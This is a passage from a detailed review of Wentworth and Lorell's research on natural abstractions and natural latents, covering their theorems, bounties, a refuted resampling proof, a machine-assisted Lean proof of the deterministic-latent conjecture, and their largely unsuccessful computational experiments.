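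Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged that the post doesn't specify which features of a geometry the clustering should use, which they considered probably the largest gap. They also acknowledged that if a room contains several objects, the definition gives one variable for all their geometries together, much as the Lightcone Theorem gave a single bag of abstractions.

### Two ideal reasoners in a bar

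The following month, *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* extended the theorem from probabilities to computer programs. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised reasoner that considers every program that could have produced its observations and gives more weight to the shorter ones. No real computer could run one. In its example, a customer and a bartender are both Solomonoff inductors. The customer points at an unfamiliar drink, asks for "one of those", and gets what they expected. This is puzzling, because the customer might have been sorting drinks by colour while the bartender sorted them by alcohol content.

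The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x. Let each string xᵢ describe one drink. A program combines a shared string Λ with an individual string φᵢ to reproduce each xᵢ. The two conditions become:

- **Mediation:** Λ and all the φᵢ together are within ε bits of the shortest description of all the drinks that has this form.
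- **Redundancy:** for each drink taken alone, Λ and some individual string are within ε′ bits of the shortest such description of it.

The first condition puts everything that several drinks share into Λ. The second keeps out anything that is not common to all of them, because it would make the description of some drink longer than necessary. If Λ satisfies the first condition and Λ′ the second, then

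K(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x))

where x stands for all the drinks together and O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of". In other words, a short program can compute Λ′ from Λ.

Suppose the customer and the bartender can each sort the drinks so that every group has its own natural latent and different groups share no information. Only one such sorting is possible, because two drinks that share information have to go in the same group. The customer and the bartender therefore end up with the same groups and nearly the same description of each.

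This condition is hard to meet. All drinks are liquids in containers, so no two groups of them are really unrelated. The post handles this by counting only information beyond what both reasoners already know, and suggests that natural latents may organise that background knowledge too. It also assumes that both reasoners agree on what counts as a single drink, which it calls its "most egregious simplification".

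A later reviewer on the forum found the mathematics intriguing but noted that the post had no rigorous examples and no proof that such latents exist. The reviewer suggested that it would probably work to choose a program Λ, feed it long random strings, and use its outputs as the data. The reviewer also thought that categories depend partly on what an agent values, since some features matter more for its decisions, and that this formalism leaves values out.

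The result also doesn't solve the encoding problem, because a short program can take an impossibly long time to run. For example, a program that unscrambles a number by trying every possibility may be only a few lines long. Two minds whose concepts were related by such a program would be "isomorphic" but unable to understand each other.

### Whose observations?

A natural latent is defined relative to a set of parts and a probability distribution, and both depend on someone's observations. Soto (2024) made a related objection in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, a conversation with Wentworth. Pressure is a useful summary of a gas for people, who care about large-scale patterns, but someone who cared only about one molecule's position would learn practically nothing about it from the pressure.

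Wentworth answered that pressure, temperature and volume would still be the right summary for that person. The molecule's later position is part of the gas's later state, and because of chaos, no realistic measurement made much earlier could predict it better than those three quantities do. Observers can choose what to ignore only from the information their instruments picked up.

This reply makes natural abstractions depend on an observer's senses rather than its goals. Soto pointed out that an observer with different senses might then have different natural abstractions, and Wentworth agreed. Soto then asked about an AI system that, during training, developed a goal involving tiny molecular patterns. Its concepts might shift to fit that goal, and researchers who looked inside the system might not recognise them.

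Wentworth answered that some goals reward general intelligence. In a game that reveals how to win only near the end, a good player gathers resources and information that would help with almost any goal. Such a player needs many concepts and the ability to pick up new ones when they become useful. Wentworth thinks that humans have this ability and that any AI system powerful enough to be dangerous will have it too. People could therefore learn the system's molecular concepts once they paid attention to them, and the system would probably already track most general facts about people. Senses are also less of a limit, since people can't see infrared but can build a thermal camera.

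Soto found this reasonable but wanted more quantitative arguments, which seems right. The theorem shows that two observers who model the same parts with the same probabilities will agree on the natural latent, if one exists, but not that general intelligence leads different observers to the same parts. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, a later introduction to the work, makes this point in practical terms. Aliens who landed on Earth might lack human concepts until they had looked around with senses similar to ours. Language models have learned mostly from human text rather than the physical world, so the environment that shaped their concepts differs somewhat from ours.

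## Attempts to compute natural abstractions in practice

Wentworth always meant to test the theory with working programs. In the original version of *The Plan*, his 2021 account of how he hoped to solve alignment, he expected most of the work to go into crossing the "theory-practice gap" between understanding a concept and building something that uses it. He privately estimated three years to settle the core concepts and five to cross the gap. He also hoped that trying to build an abstraction thermometer would keep the theory grounded. None of the attempts he had described by the end of 2024 produced anything close to one.

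### Early calculations

The first attempt, *Computing Natural Abstractions* (April 2021), used an easy case, a linear network of 50,000 variables. Wentworth laid the variables out on a plane and connected only nearby ones, so that most pairs would be far apart, as they are in physical space. In an ordinary random network of the same size and with a similar number of connections, a typical pair is only about six steps apart. The summaries were small, but the method did not extend to chaotic systems.

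That September, a commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Update* asked which programming language and how much computing power the experiments would use. Wentworth promised to post the details later and expected the code to take much less time than the theory. Other commenters suggested ways around the computational obstacle. One was to train a neural network to generate some variables given others, which would give rough estimates of the information they share. Another was to study linear systems with feedback before attempting chaotic systems.

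Wentworth had hoped to have efficient algorithms for simulated environments by mid-2022. In the 2022 update to *The Plan*, he wrote that this "basically didn't happen". He mentioned two experiments from that year but had not written up either.

One attempt used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and every other cell dies or stays dead. These rules produce patterns that people readily name, such as the glider, a group of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. A program that computes natural abstractions ought to find gliders. Wentworth and another researcher, Jeffery Andrade, both tried to calculate natural abstractions in the game, but this "basically did not work". Wentworth did not specify which abstractions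 they looked for or how the calculation failed.

Gliders seem hard to capture with the definitions of the time. After twelve steps, a glider occupies none of the cells it started in, so no fixed set of cells corresponds to it. Many collisions also destroy it, so nothing about it has to be conserved in the long run. A definition that starts from a fixed list of variables would have to deal with both problems, though they may not be why the attempt failed.

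Wentworth reported more success with the other experiment, in which he tried to calculate what he called "local" natural abstractions in a small network that generates images of handwritten digits. He wrote that this worked "quite well", but gave no figures and did not define "local". In 2023 he said that his checks on digit networks the previous summer were based on information at a distance, so they did not test redundancy or minimal latents.

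An earlier test used a mathematical model of how *E. coli* moves towards food. It failed, and Wentworth explained more about why. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, he recalls looking for a simple probabilistic model, called naive Bayes, embedded in a physical system. In naive Bayes, several observations are independent given one hidden variable, the same structure as mediation. The equations for matching naive Bayes to the system turned out to be linear, so he could try them on the *E. coli* model.

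The problem was extremely unstable numerically, so tiny changes in the input could completely change the answer. A simple example is the pair of equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001, whose solution is x = 1 and y = 1. If the last number changes to 2.0002, the solution becomes x = 0 and y = 2. Wentworth concluded that his conditions were too weak to determine which model the cell contained. He suggested that one missing condition was that the variables in an agent's model should correspond to things in its environment. The test was about finding an agent's beliefs, not natural abstractions, but it gave him a reason to study abstraction first.

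By the end of 2022, Wentworth thought theory was progressing considerably faster than he had expected and practice slightly slower. He noted that this can be a sign that a theory is losing touch with reality, but the difference was too small to worry him yet. A computational experiment took him a couple of weeks at most, while each round of theory took far longer, so he considered theory the bottleneck. His next practical step was to implement algorithms based on the exponential-family result, but he withdrew the proof of that result within a few months.

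### The image editor

With natural latents, Wentworth and Lorell had a definition that could handle approximation, and they went straight to building a product. They wanted feedback from users on how well the theory worked so they could keep improving it. From late 2023 they spent three to four months on an image editor based on a standard image-generating network.

Wentworth and Lorell planned to find natural latents inside the network and edit them. Similar editors already existed, but they hoped that natural latents would match human concepts better, so that an edit would feel like changing a thing in the picture. Suppose someone wants to turn a person's head to the left. With an ordinary brush, they have to redraw the nose, the ears and the shadow on the neck separately. Any one of these is enough to tell roughly which way the head is facing, so the head's direction is a plausible natural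 latent, and changing it should change all of them together.

Wentworth called the project a "speedrun" because he and Lorell tried the easiest and crudest method at every step. They thought it probably wouldn't work, but expected to learn something from the failure. The editor did not work very well, and they learned little from it. They came to see the project as "a pretty major mistake".

Wentworth published no measurements or user tests, but he did say they wanted to be able to do things like move one person's head in an image. With the digit network in 2022, he had been satisfied if anything in the image moved in any natural way. He judged the two attempts about equally successful, so his verdicts differed mostly because the later standard was higher. The later task was probably harder too, since a 512-by-512-pixel colour picture contains about a thousand times as many values as a digit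 image.

The speedrun was also a poor way to get feedback. When a crude program produces a bad edit, the picture doesn't show whether the fault is in the theory or in one of the shortcuts. Measuring the mediation and redundancy errors of each candidate latent would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Wentworth reported no such measurements.

### Fluids and a second image project

Later in 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent several weeks trying to apply natural latents to fluid mechanics. Fluid simulations require a lot of computation because small eddies affect large flows. Halving the width of the cells in a three-dimensional simulation multiplies their number by eight, and the program usually has to halve its time step too, so the amount of computation rises about sixteenfold. Engineers avoid much of this computation by working out which summary of the small-scale motion to keep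 and writing a separate level of the simulation for it.

Wentworth hoped that natural latents could be used to find these summaries automatically and, ideally, to build a simulator that would make all existing ones obsolete. This would have been a much clearer test than the image editor, because anyone could compare the simulator's accuracy with that of existing ones using the same amount of compute. By the end of the year the work had produced nothing notable, and Wentworth did not explain where it got stuck.

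Wentworth and Lorell were by then working on another project with an image generator. Wentworth said they might write more about it later, but he did not describe its design, target or results.

A commenter thought they would do better to engage with artificial life and computational biology, which already had experience connecting theory to real systems. Wentworth agreed that systems biology was one of the main fields where his tools should apply. But he thought artificial life consisted mostly of interesting simulations with no general theory behind them, so he could learn little from it about making that connection.

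### The three experiments promised in 2021

| Experiment | What Wentworth and Lorell had reported by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Simulate something realistic and check whether a small summary captures what matters far away | Small summaries in an artificial linear network, failure in the Game of Life, nothing notable for fluids |
| Check whether people recognise the summaries | Some natural-looking changes in a digit network, poor results from the image editor, no published test with people |
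| Train different systems in a world with known abstractions and look for them inside | No experiment of this kind; the closest was the iris test, which ran one clustering program twice |

A reviewer of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* asked what would count as success or failure. Wentworth's later accounts don't set a threshold, such as how small a summary has to be or how many people have to recognise it. Without one, the failures hardly count against the hypothesis, since they might only show that the algorithms were bad. The lack of a threshold also makes the digit network weak evidence for the hypothesis.

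Another reader worried that if Wentworth designed both the simulated world and the program that perceives it, any human-like concepts in the output might come from him. Wentworth replied that the key results involve no observer. He expected information at a distance to be as objective as the conservation of energy, which holds whoever writes down the equations. This is a good defence of the definition, but the experimenter still has to choose the variables and the approximations, and either could introduce human concepts.

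Wentworth's design for the thermometer also changed. In 2021 he wanted to compute abstractions directly from a simulation, then check whether trained systems had learned them. By 2023 he described a "pragmascope", which would train a neural network on an environment and read the abstractions from the network's internal structure. To know which structures to read, he would need a "grand theorem" showing that certain structures in trained systems come to match natural abstractions in the environment. He did not have this theorem, without which the pragmascope would show only what one network had learned. The 2021 version would have been harder to compute but could have provided an independent check on whether trained systems learn natural abstractions.

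At the end of 2024, a commenter reminded Wentworth of his warning about theory losing touch with reality. The commenter suspected that most of the difficulty lay in getting good results for deep learning, so that more theorems about other settings would not be much progress. Wentworth answered that bridging the gap between theory and reality had been about as hard as he expected. He worried more about the opposite mistake, learning things about today's networks that would not matter for later ones. For example, a future model might work by simulating a whole society of people talking to each other. Findings about how a language model handles text might still be true of it, but the text would relate very differently to the model's effects on the world. This is a real risk, but a theory that applies to all networks should also apply to current ones, which are the ones available for testing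 it.

### Pictures or text

Both of the larger network projects used image generators, although most researchers studying the insides of neural networks were working on language models. Wentworth called the focus on language models a mistake. He was more interested in the patterns networks learn from the world than in the networks themselves, and he wanted data as close to the physical world as possible. Text consists of symbols people have already chosen, so it starts at a high level of description.

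His example was a researcher who finds a statistical relationship between the words "human" and "dog" inside a language model. What this reveals about actual humans and dogs is a complicated question. In an image generator, the researcher first has to understand the lower-level patterns that make up a human or a dog, but a relationship between the two then gives fairly direct information about the physical world, such as where dogs tend to be relative to people.

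One commenter did not see why the domain mattered so much. Researchers were still asking basic questions, such as when networks become modular or how they correct their own errors, and the commenter presumed the answers would be similar for images and text. The commenter agreed that images suited Wentworth's purpose, but thought researchers could work on other important problems without them. Wentworth replied that researchers will eventually have to connect what is inside a network to what is outside it, and that this looks so far off partly because they study language models.

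Another commenter objected that images are messier data than text. A picture is a grid of colour values taken from one angle in one light, and the viewer has to recognise, say, a chair in it before doing anything useful with it, whereas text comes with that work already done. One reply was that this processing is what needs explaining. Someone else added that the simplest and most robust concepts are nouns, which a language model receives more or less ready-made, so studying language models would reveal little about where those concepts come from.

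There was also a practical argument for language models. One commenter had heard that many techniques work better on larger, more capable models, perhaps because their internal representations are better organised. Others doubted this, and one expected larger models to be harder to interpret. If the first commenter is right, a small image network may be a bad place to look for clean concepts even if the theory is correct. Another commenter suggested trying the ideas on an image model far larger than necessary, though this could require too much compute.

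Wentworth's choice of images over text seems right for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis, because text already reflects its writers' concepts. Photographs are better but still show human influence, since people choose what to photograph and usually put a recognisable object in the middle. Data from a physical simulation would avoid this problem, which is another reason why the lack of results for fluids is disappointing.

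### What convergence between networks can show

In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell cite other people's evidence that neural networks converge, but report no neural-network experiment of their own. Huh and colleagues, for example, argued in 2024 that different modern networks come to represent the world in similar ways. Wentworth and Lorell use this evidence to motivate their work, because they think convergence is already common in practice but lacks a mathematical account of when it is guaranteed.

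Representations that are similar across networks need not be natural latents. For example, many image networks learn to detect edges, and a detector might respond to a vertical edge in one small patch of an image. A distant patch usually gives little information about whether that edge is there, so the edge is not redundant between the two patches, even if many networks detect it. Conversely, two networks might contain the same natural latent but encode it so differently that a comparison of their activations finds no similarity.

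A direct test would have to measure mediation and redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a bicycle's colour, which is redundant across small patches of a picture if each patch alone reveals it. Suppose the bicycle is equally likely to be any of eight colours, so the colour carries 3 bits, and each of two patches leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty about it. The colour is then a good redundant variable but probably not a natural latent, because the patches also share other information, such as the lighting and the angle of the frame. A researcher could look inside a network for a variable that accounts for nearly everything the patches share. If the patches share only 0.05 bits once that variable is known, then by the theorem, knowing the variable leaves at most 0.05 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.25 bits of uncertainty about the colour.

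An experiment can't refute that guarantee, because it is a mathematical result. If the measured uncertainty were 1 bit, either one of the measurements would be wrong or the network's predictions wouldn't match the real pictures. Experiments can, however, show whether realistic data contain variables for which both errors are small, and whether people would recognise those variables as their own concepts.

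## Bounties, corrections and the move to formal papers

The guarantee also assumes that two minds make exactly the same predictions, which real minds never do. Wentworth and Lorell had hoped to prove that small differences in prediction lead only to small differences in natural latents. In June 2024, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* showed that this is false.

### A channel that may be broken

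The counterexample is a channel that carries a message of a million random bits, with input X₁ and output X₂. If the channel works, X₁ and X₂ are identical, and the message is an exact natural latent. If it is broken, X₂ consists of random bits independent of X₁, and the natural latent is empty.

Alice assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a million billion, to the channel being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to it working. The KL divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, which looks small compared with the system's million-bit message.

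Alice uses the message as her latent. The input determines it exactly, and the output leaves an average of about 1,000,000 × 2⁻⁵⁰ bits of uncertainty about it, or a billionth of a bit. Bob uses an empty latent, which is trivially redundant and fails mediation by about a billionth of a bit. Under each agent's own predictions, both latents are almost perfectly natural, but Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none. In general, with a divergence of k bits, the sizes of the two latents can differ by nearly 2ᵏ bits before the errors become large.

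One commenter wasn't sure that this was a defect, because a short paper with a decisive experiment can change how a neuroscientist divides up the brain, and perhaps it should. The same commenter doubted that a realistic agent would settle on one latent here, since people with two incompatible theories usually keep both and try to find out which is right. Alice and Bob could find out with a single test, because a broken channel has only a 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of reproducing the message by accident. The example therefore seems to be better evidence about KL divergence than about real minds. But a theorem still has to exclude such cases, and requiring closeness in KL divergence doesn't exclude them.

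Wentworth and Lorell considered changing the measure of closeness, assuming a single true distribution that both agents approximate, or requiring natural latents to survive updates. For the last option, they tried a construction from *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, which redraws each variable given the others and uses the new values as the latent. Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal, but Alice and Bob now agree, to within about 100 bits, on what a given value of the latent implies about the channel. In July 2024 Wentworth and Lorell proved a general bound of this kind, which they called mediocre because it grows with the number of variables.

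The following month, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* took a different approach to robustness. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car. Suppose an observer mixes a distribution for markers with one for cars, and a latent is natural over the mixture to within ε. Suppose also that, to a first approximation, small changes to the mixture's weights don't change the error. Then the latent is natural over each component, with an error of at most ε divided by that component's weight. With equal weights and an error of 0.01 bits over the mixture, the error is at most 0.02 bits for both markers and cars.

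Bob's empty latent fails this test, because its mediation error rises from a billionth of a bit to about 500,000 bits if he raises the probability that the channel works from 2⁻⁵⁰ to one half. But the theorem concerns a single observer's mixture, so it doesn't prove that two observers with slightly different predictions will have matching latents.

### Two questions for $1,000

By March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell had drafted a formal paper, *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies*. An ontology here is the set of latent variables an agent uses to model the world. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions, and ask when Alice can guarantee that Bob's latents contain hers.

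The draft used stochastic natural latents, which can contain randomness of their own. It therefore still needed the awkward assumption that the two latents are related only through the observations. Alice can make this true by redrawing her latent with fresh random bits, but the assumption took a whole section to explain.

A deterministic natural latent, which each observation almost determines, has no random part, but it is much less general than a stochastic one. For example, a coin's exact bias is a useful latent that no finite number of flips reveals. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know whether they could give up stochastic latents without losing anything important, and on 21 April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof.

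A latent Λ is a stochastic natural latent to within ε if

I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε, I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε

The first inequality is mediation. The others require each observation to reveal almost everything about Λ that the pair reveals, even if the pair leaves a great deal unknown. The conjecture was that there is then a deterministic natural latent Λ′ with

I(X₁; X₂ | Λ′) ≤ Cε, H(Λ′ | X₁) ≤ Cε and H(Λ′ | X₂) ≤ Cε

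where C is a small constant. Wentworth and Lorell suggested that 2 or 3 would do.

One reader gave the example of a bathroom where the temperature affects both whether the mirror is foggy and whether someone has goose pimples. Neither reveals the exact temperature. But if the mirror clears at about the same temperature at which goose pimples appear, either one shows whether the temperature is above or below that point, and this coarser fact is a deterministic latent.

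In some cases the deterministic latent is a constant, which carries no information. For two flips of a coin from the drawer, the largest stochastic error of "which coin it was" is 0.21 bits. A constant has no redundancy error and a mediation error of 0.32 bits, so it meets the conjecture's conditions with C of about 1.5.

A harder question, posed on 6 May, was whether every pair of variables has an approximately maximal redundant variable. Such a variable, Ω, is approximately determined by the two variables and approximately redundant between them, and once Ω is known, any other approximately redundant variable reveals almost nothing more about the two. A proof with good enough error bounds would also answer the earlier question about deterministic latents, so it could earn both $500 prizes.

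In the exact case, the maximal redundant variable is easy to find using a graph with a dot for each value of X₁ and each value of X₂, and a line between any two values that can occur together. An exactly redundant variable must have the same probabilities at both ends of every line, and therefore throughout each connected group of dots. The maximal redundant variable is the group that contains the observed values. This method fails when every combination of values has at least a tiny probability, because all the dots are then connected.

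A commenter sketched a possible counterexample to the approximate version of the conjecture. It uses many independent pairs of bits, where the two bits in each pair usually match. A copy of any one bit is redundant to within some allowed error. But for a variable that covered every pair, the errors would add up, and the total could exceed any fixed multiple of the allowed error. The commenter did not work out the example fully, but it suggests the conjecture may need a limit on which systems it covers.

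### The proof that failed

Wentworth and Lorell spent most of the next four months on the deterministic-latent question. On 22 August they announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, closed the bounty and awarded it to themselves. They planned to abandon stochastic latents almost entirely.

The proof began by redrawing the latent so that it satisfied one redundancy condition exactly. It then picked a latent at least as good as the new one, for which reducing any error would increase another. Finally, it merged values of that latent that gave the same predictions about one of the observations, much as the bathroom example merges temperatures into two ranges.

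The redrawing step depended on a theorem in Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). Suppose X₁ and X₂ each give the same information about Λ as the pair does, to within ε. If Λ is replaced by Λ′, drawn from Λ's distribution given X₂ alone, then X₁ adds no information about Λ′ once X₂ is known. Wentworth and Lorell claimed that X₂ also adds at most 9ε of information about Λ′ once X₁ is known.

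The proof replaced KL divergence with a squared distance, which is easier to handle. The two measures almost match, up to a factor of 2, when the distributions are close enough. To bring the distributions that close, Wentworth and Lorell replaced Λ with a constant most of the time, which shrinks every error in proportion. They could then use ordinary geometry. Three steps of equal length lead at most three times as far as one step, and squaring the three gives the factor of nine.

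In October Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake while working through the proof to gain experience and perhaps improve its bound. The approximation requires the ratio of the two probabilities to be near 1, and shrinking both by the same factor leaves that ratio unchanged. If one distribution gives an outcome a small probability p and the other gives it a millionth of p, the true divergence is more than six times what the approximation gives, however small p is.

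Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample to the theorem itself, in which the error was more than ten times the original, above the theorem's limit of nine. Working with Lorell and Wentworth, they later found cases in which the ratio grows without limit. Gillen was at first so sure of the proof that he spent a full day looking for a numerical error in his code. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples before publication and had also attributed them to numerical error.

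This statement was exact enough to refute, as the 2023 reviewers had wanted, and Gillen and Harwood refuted it within about two months. Wentworth and Lorell confirmed the problem, posted updates as they tried to repair the proof, and soon estimated a more than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

### A different measure of error

On 31 October, Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved a version of the resampling theorem with another measure:

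JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M)

where M is an equal mixture of P and Q. If someone tosses a fair coin to choose between P and Q and then draws a sample, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is how many bits the sample reveals about the choice. Its square root obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The geometric argument therefore works for errors of any size, without the faulty approximation.

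Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the original latent's two redundancy errors and ε_med its mediation error, all in this new measure. A latent redrawn from X₁ satisfies one redundancy condition exactly, and its other errors are at most

(2√ε₁ + √ε₂)² for redundancy and (2√ε₁ + √ε_med)² for mediation

If all three original errors are 0.01 bits, both limits are 0.09 bits, again nine times each original error. The theorem also covers mediation, which the failed one did not.

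It does not repair the August proof, which used KL divergence throughout, and Lorell was unsure whether to switch the rest of the theory to the new measure. Jensen–Shannon divergence has an advantage for the broken channel because it puts Alice's and Bob's predictions almost 1 bit apart, the largest value possible. But this upper limit also makes it a poor measure of large failures. An empty latent for a working channel misses a million bits of shared information, yet its mediation error can't exceed 1 bit. Commenters also pointed out that KL divergence has a clear meaning, because it measures how much worse predictions are, or how many extra bits compression takes, when using the wrong distribution.

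### A proof by machine

Gillen and Harwood kept trying to prove the original conjecture. In January 2026 they reported in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Harwood and Gillen, 2026) that they had failed but believed it was true. For a pair of observations, they compared the sum of the three errors for the best stochastic latent they could find with the sum for the best deterministic one. When each observation had two possible values, the deterministic sum was never more than about 1.82 times the stochastic sum. A search over observations with three values found no reliable ratio above 1.79.

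Their attempts at a proof started from three deterministic latents that are always available: a constant, a copy of X₁ and a copy of X₂. At least one of these usually did well in their small examples, but a commenter showed that the three aren't enough in general. If two strings share their first thousand bits and each has another thousand unrelated bits, the shared bits are an exact natural latent, but a constant or a copy of either string has an error of a thousand bits.

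Harwood and Gillen guessed that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two. About seven months later, on 11 August 2026, Lorell published a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, after roughly a month of experiments with frontier language models. The proof shows that for any two observations with finitely many values, and any latent, there is a function of the observations whose deterministic errors add up to at most C times the sum of the latent's stochastic errors. A reader who had independently written out the conjecture in Lean confirmed that the proof also covered that version.

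The proof gave C = 1,771, so a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits guaranteed a deterministic one with a total error of at most 1.77 bits. Other contributors, also using AI models, reduced the constant to 96 and extended the result to more than two observations, with a bound that depends on the number of observations. They also showed that C can't be below about 1.95. Even the improved constant is too large for many applications, and Lorell did not write out the argument in prose because it was hard to follow. The answer to the bounty question is therefore yes, but Wentworth and Lorell did not get the small constant or the explanation they wanted.

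The result is about the sum of the errors, and a stricter version fails. Suppose two fair bits match 90% of the time. A stochastic latent that records the first bit one time in a hundred, and is otherwise blank, lowers the mediation error by 1% and raises the redundancy error by 0.005 bits. Any deterministic latent that lowers the mediation error raises the redundancy error by at least 0.47 bits. An AI model found this family of examples, in which the ratio between the two increases in redundancy error can be arbitrarily large.

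The question about maximal redundant variables was still open when Lorell's proof appeared. A reader asked about progress on it, and nobody reported any.

### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell had posted the rewritten paper in early September 2025, between the announcement of the August proof and the discovery of its flaw. The flaw did not affect the paper because none of the paper's proofs uses resampling. They instead require Alice's latent to be deterministic.

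| | March 2025 draft | September 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness in Alice's latent | Any amount | Very little |
| Redundancy | Dropping any one observable loses almost no information about the latent | Each observable alone almost determines the latent |
| Observables in the translation theorem | Any number | Two |
| Assumption about how the latents relate | Only through the observables | None |
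| Guarantee | Bob's latent contains everything that Alice's reveals about the observables | Bob's latent determines Alice's |

In the theorem, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that makes X₁ and X₂ independent. Alice can guarantee that her latent Λᴬ is a function of Bob's latent Λᴮ, whichever one he uses, if and only if Λᴬ is natural.

For the "if" direction, suppose Alice's latent Λᴬ is natural, so each observable determines it. Bob's latent Λᴮ is a mediator, and a mediator determines anything that each observable determines, so Λᴮ determines Λᴬ. In the approximate case, by the earlier bound, Λᴮ leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λᴬ, where ε_med is Bob's mediation error and ε_red is Alice's redundancy error.

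For the "only if" direction, suppose Alice has the guarantee. Bob can use X₁ as his latent, because someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. By the guarantee, X₁ then determines Λᴬ. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ determines Λᴬ too. Alice's latent is therefore redundant, and since it is a mediator by assumption, it is natural. If the guarantee holds only to within ε bits, each redundancy error is at most ε by the same argument.

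For example, suppose two cameras photograph a traffic light at the same moment, and their pictures have nothing in common except its colour. Alice's latent is the colour. Bob's is the number of seconds since the light's cycle began, which determines the colour. Alice's concept translates into Bob's, but not the reverse, because many times correspond to green. If Alice adopted the timer as her own latent, it would no longer be guaranteed to translate into Bob's, since he might switch to using one of the pictures as his latent, and a picture doesn't show the exact second.

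This argument also explains why the September theorem covers only two observables. With three, conditioning on X₁ alone does not usually make X₂ and X₃ independent, so Bob can't use X₁ as a mediator. He can use any two of the three together, which is why the draft's theorem, with its weaker redundancy condition, could cover any number of observables.

The "only if" direction shows only that Alice needs a natural latent if she wants a guarantee that holds for every possible Bob, including one whose only "concept" is a complete photograph. If she knew that Bob also thought in terms of the timer, she could use it and be understood. Minds with limited memory are unlikely to store raw observations as concepts, so a theorem about such minds might allow other latents to translate too.

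### Testing the assumptions

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about the two observables, though they can disagree about everything else. Wentworth and Lorell describe their results as robust to approximation, but this applies to mediation and redundancy, not to agreement. In the broken channel example, Alice's message is redundant under her predictions and Bob's empty latent is a mediator under his, each to within about a billionth of a bit. If the same bound held despite their disagreement, Bob's latent would leave almost no uncertainty about a million-bit message, but it contains no information about the message.

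Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide what they observe. Suppose a thermometer and a barometer each show one reading all day, and the two readings are unrelated. If Alice divides the observations into morning and evening, the natural latent is the pair of readings, because both halves of the day contain it. If Bob divides them by instrument, the two parts are independent and the natural latent is empty. They find different latents even though their predictions are identical and neither has made a mistake. The paper only requires Alice and Bob to find one division they share. That may be easy for two people in the same room, but it is harder to know whether a person and a very different mind would find one.

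The third assumption, that Bob's latent explains everything the observables have in common, is demanding if "latent" means a single concept. Suppose two photographs of a bicycle share its colour and the lighting, and the colour carries 3 bits. If Bob's latent covers only the lighting, his mediation error is 3 bits, and the bound allows 3 bits of uncertainty about the colour, which is the same as knowing nothing about it. Bob can meet the condition by counting everything he knows about the photographs as one large latent. The theorem then guarantees that Alice's concept is somewhere in Bob's model, but not that he has a separate concept for it.

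The paper suggests several uses for natural latents. Scientists who want their concepts to carry over into future theories could look for them, provided the new theory keeps the old predictions and explains the relevant observations through latents of its own. Natural latents may also be useful in systems with two timescales. If part of the state almost certainly stays the same for T steps while the rest mixes thoroughly, the unchanging part is an approximate natural latent between the first and last states.

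The paper also gives two informal reasons why different minds might converge. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel should tend to use it. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system that must keep working when individual inputs fail should tend to track it. The second argument resembles Wentworth's 2022 guess that robustness was the missing ingredient in selection theorems. Both arguments seem reasonable, but the paper doesn't turn either into a theorem about which latents a trained or evolved system will contain.

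The 2026 proof makes one limitation less serious. If Alice starts with a good enough stochastic latent, she now knows that a deterministic latent also exists and will translate, though her original latent may not.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat developed another formal theory of shared concepts, which *Condensation* presents as close to natural latents in its goals and methods. It starts from the problem of storing information so that someone can later answer particular questions while looking up as little as possible for each. Claude Shannon's theory of communication instead deals with encoding everything in the shortest code.

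Suppose the answer to one question consists of two random bits, a and b, and the answer to another consists of a and c. The best arrangement is to put a, b and c in separate notes, with both questions sharing the note that contains a. Answering either question then requires reading two bits, and answering both requires three. If all three bits are in one note, answering either question requires reading all three. If each question has its own complete note, answering both requires reading four bits, because a appears twice. In a perfect condensation, no question or group of questions requires reading more bits than its answer contains.

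The notes are latent variables, each labeled with the questions it helps to answer. With two questions, the shared note in a perfect condensation is an exact natural latent. The notes for each question contain no more information than its answer, so either answer determines the shared note. Answering both questions together also wastes no bits, so the answers are independent given the shared note.

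The theories differ more when there are three or more observations. Suppose a red, a blue and a green die may each independently be fair or loaded. One notebook records a thousand rolls each of the red and blue dice, another does the same for blue and green, and a third for red and green. No die appears in all three notebooks, so no useful fact can be recovered from every notebook on its own, and the September 2025 definition gives no natural latent for the three notebooks together. The 2023 definition gives one, because any two notebooks reveal whether each die is loaded, but it puts all three facts into a single variable. A condensation keeps a separate latent for each die, labelled with the two notebooks that record it.

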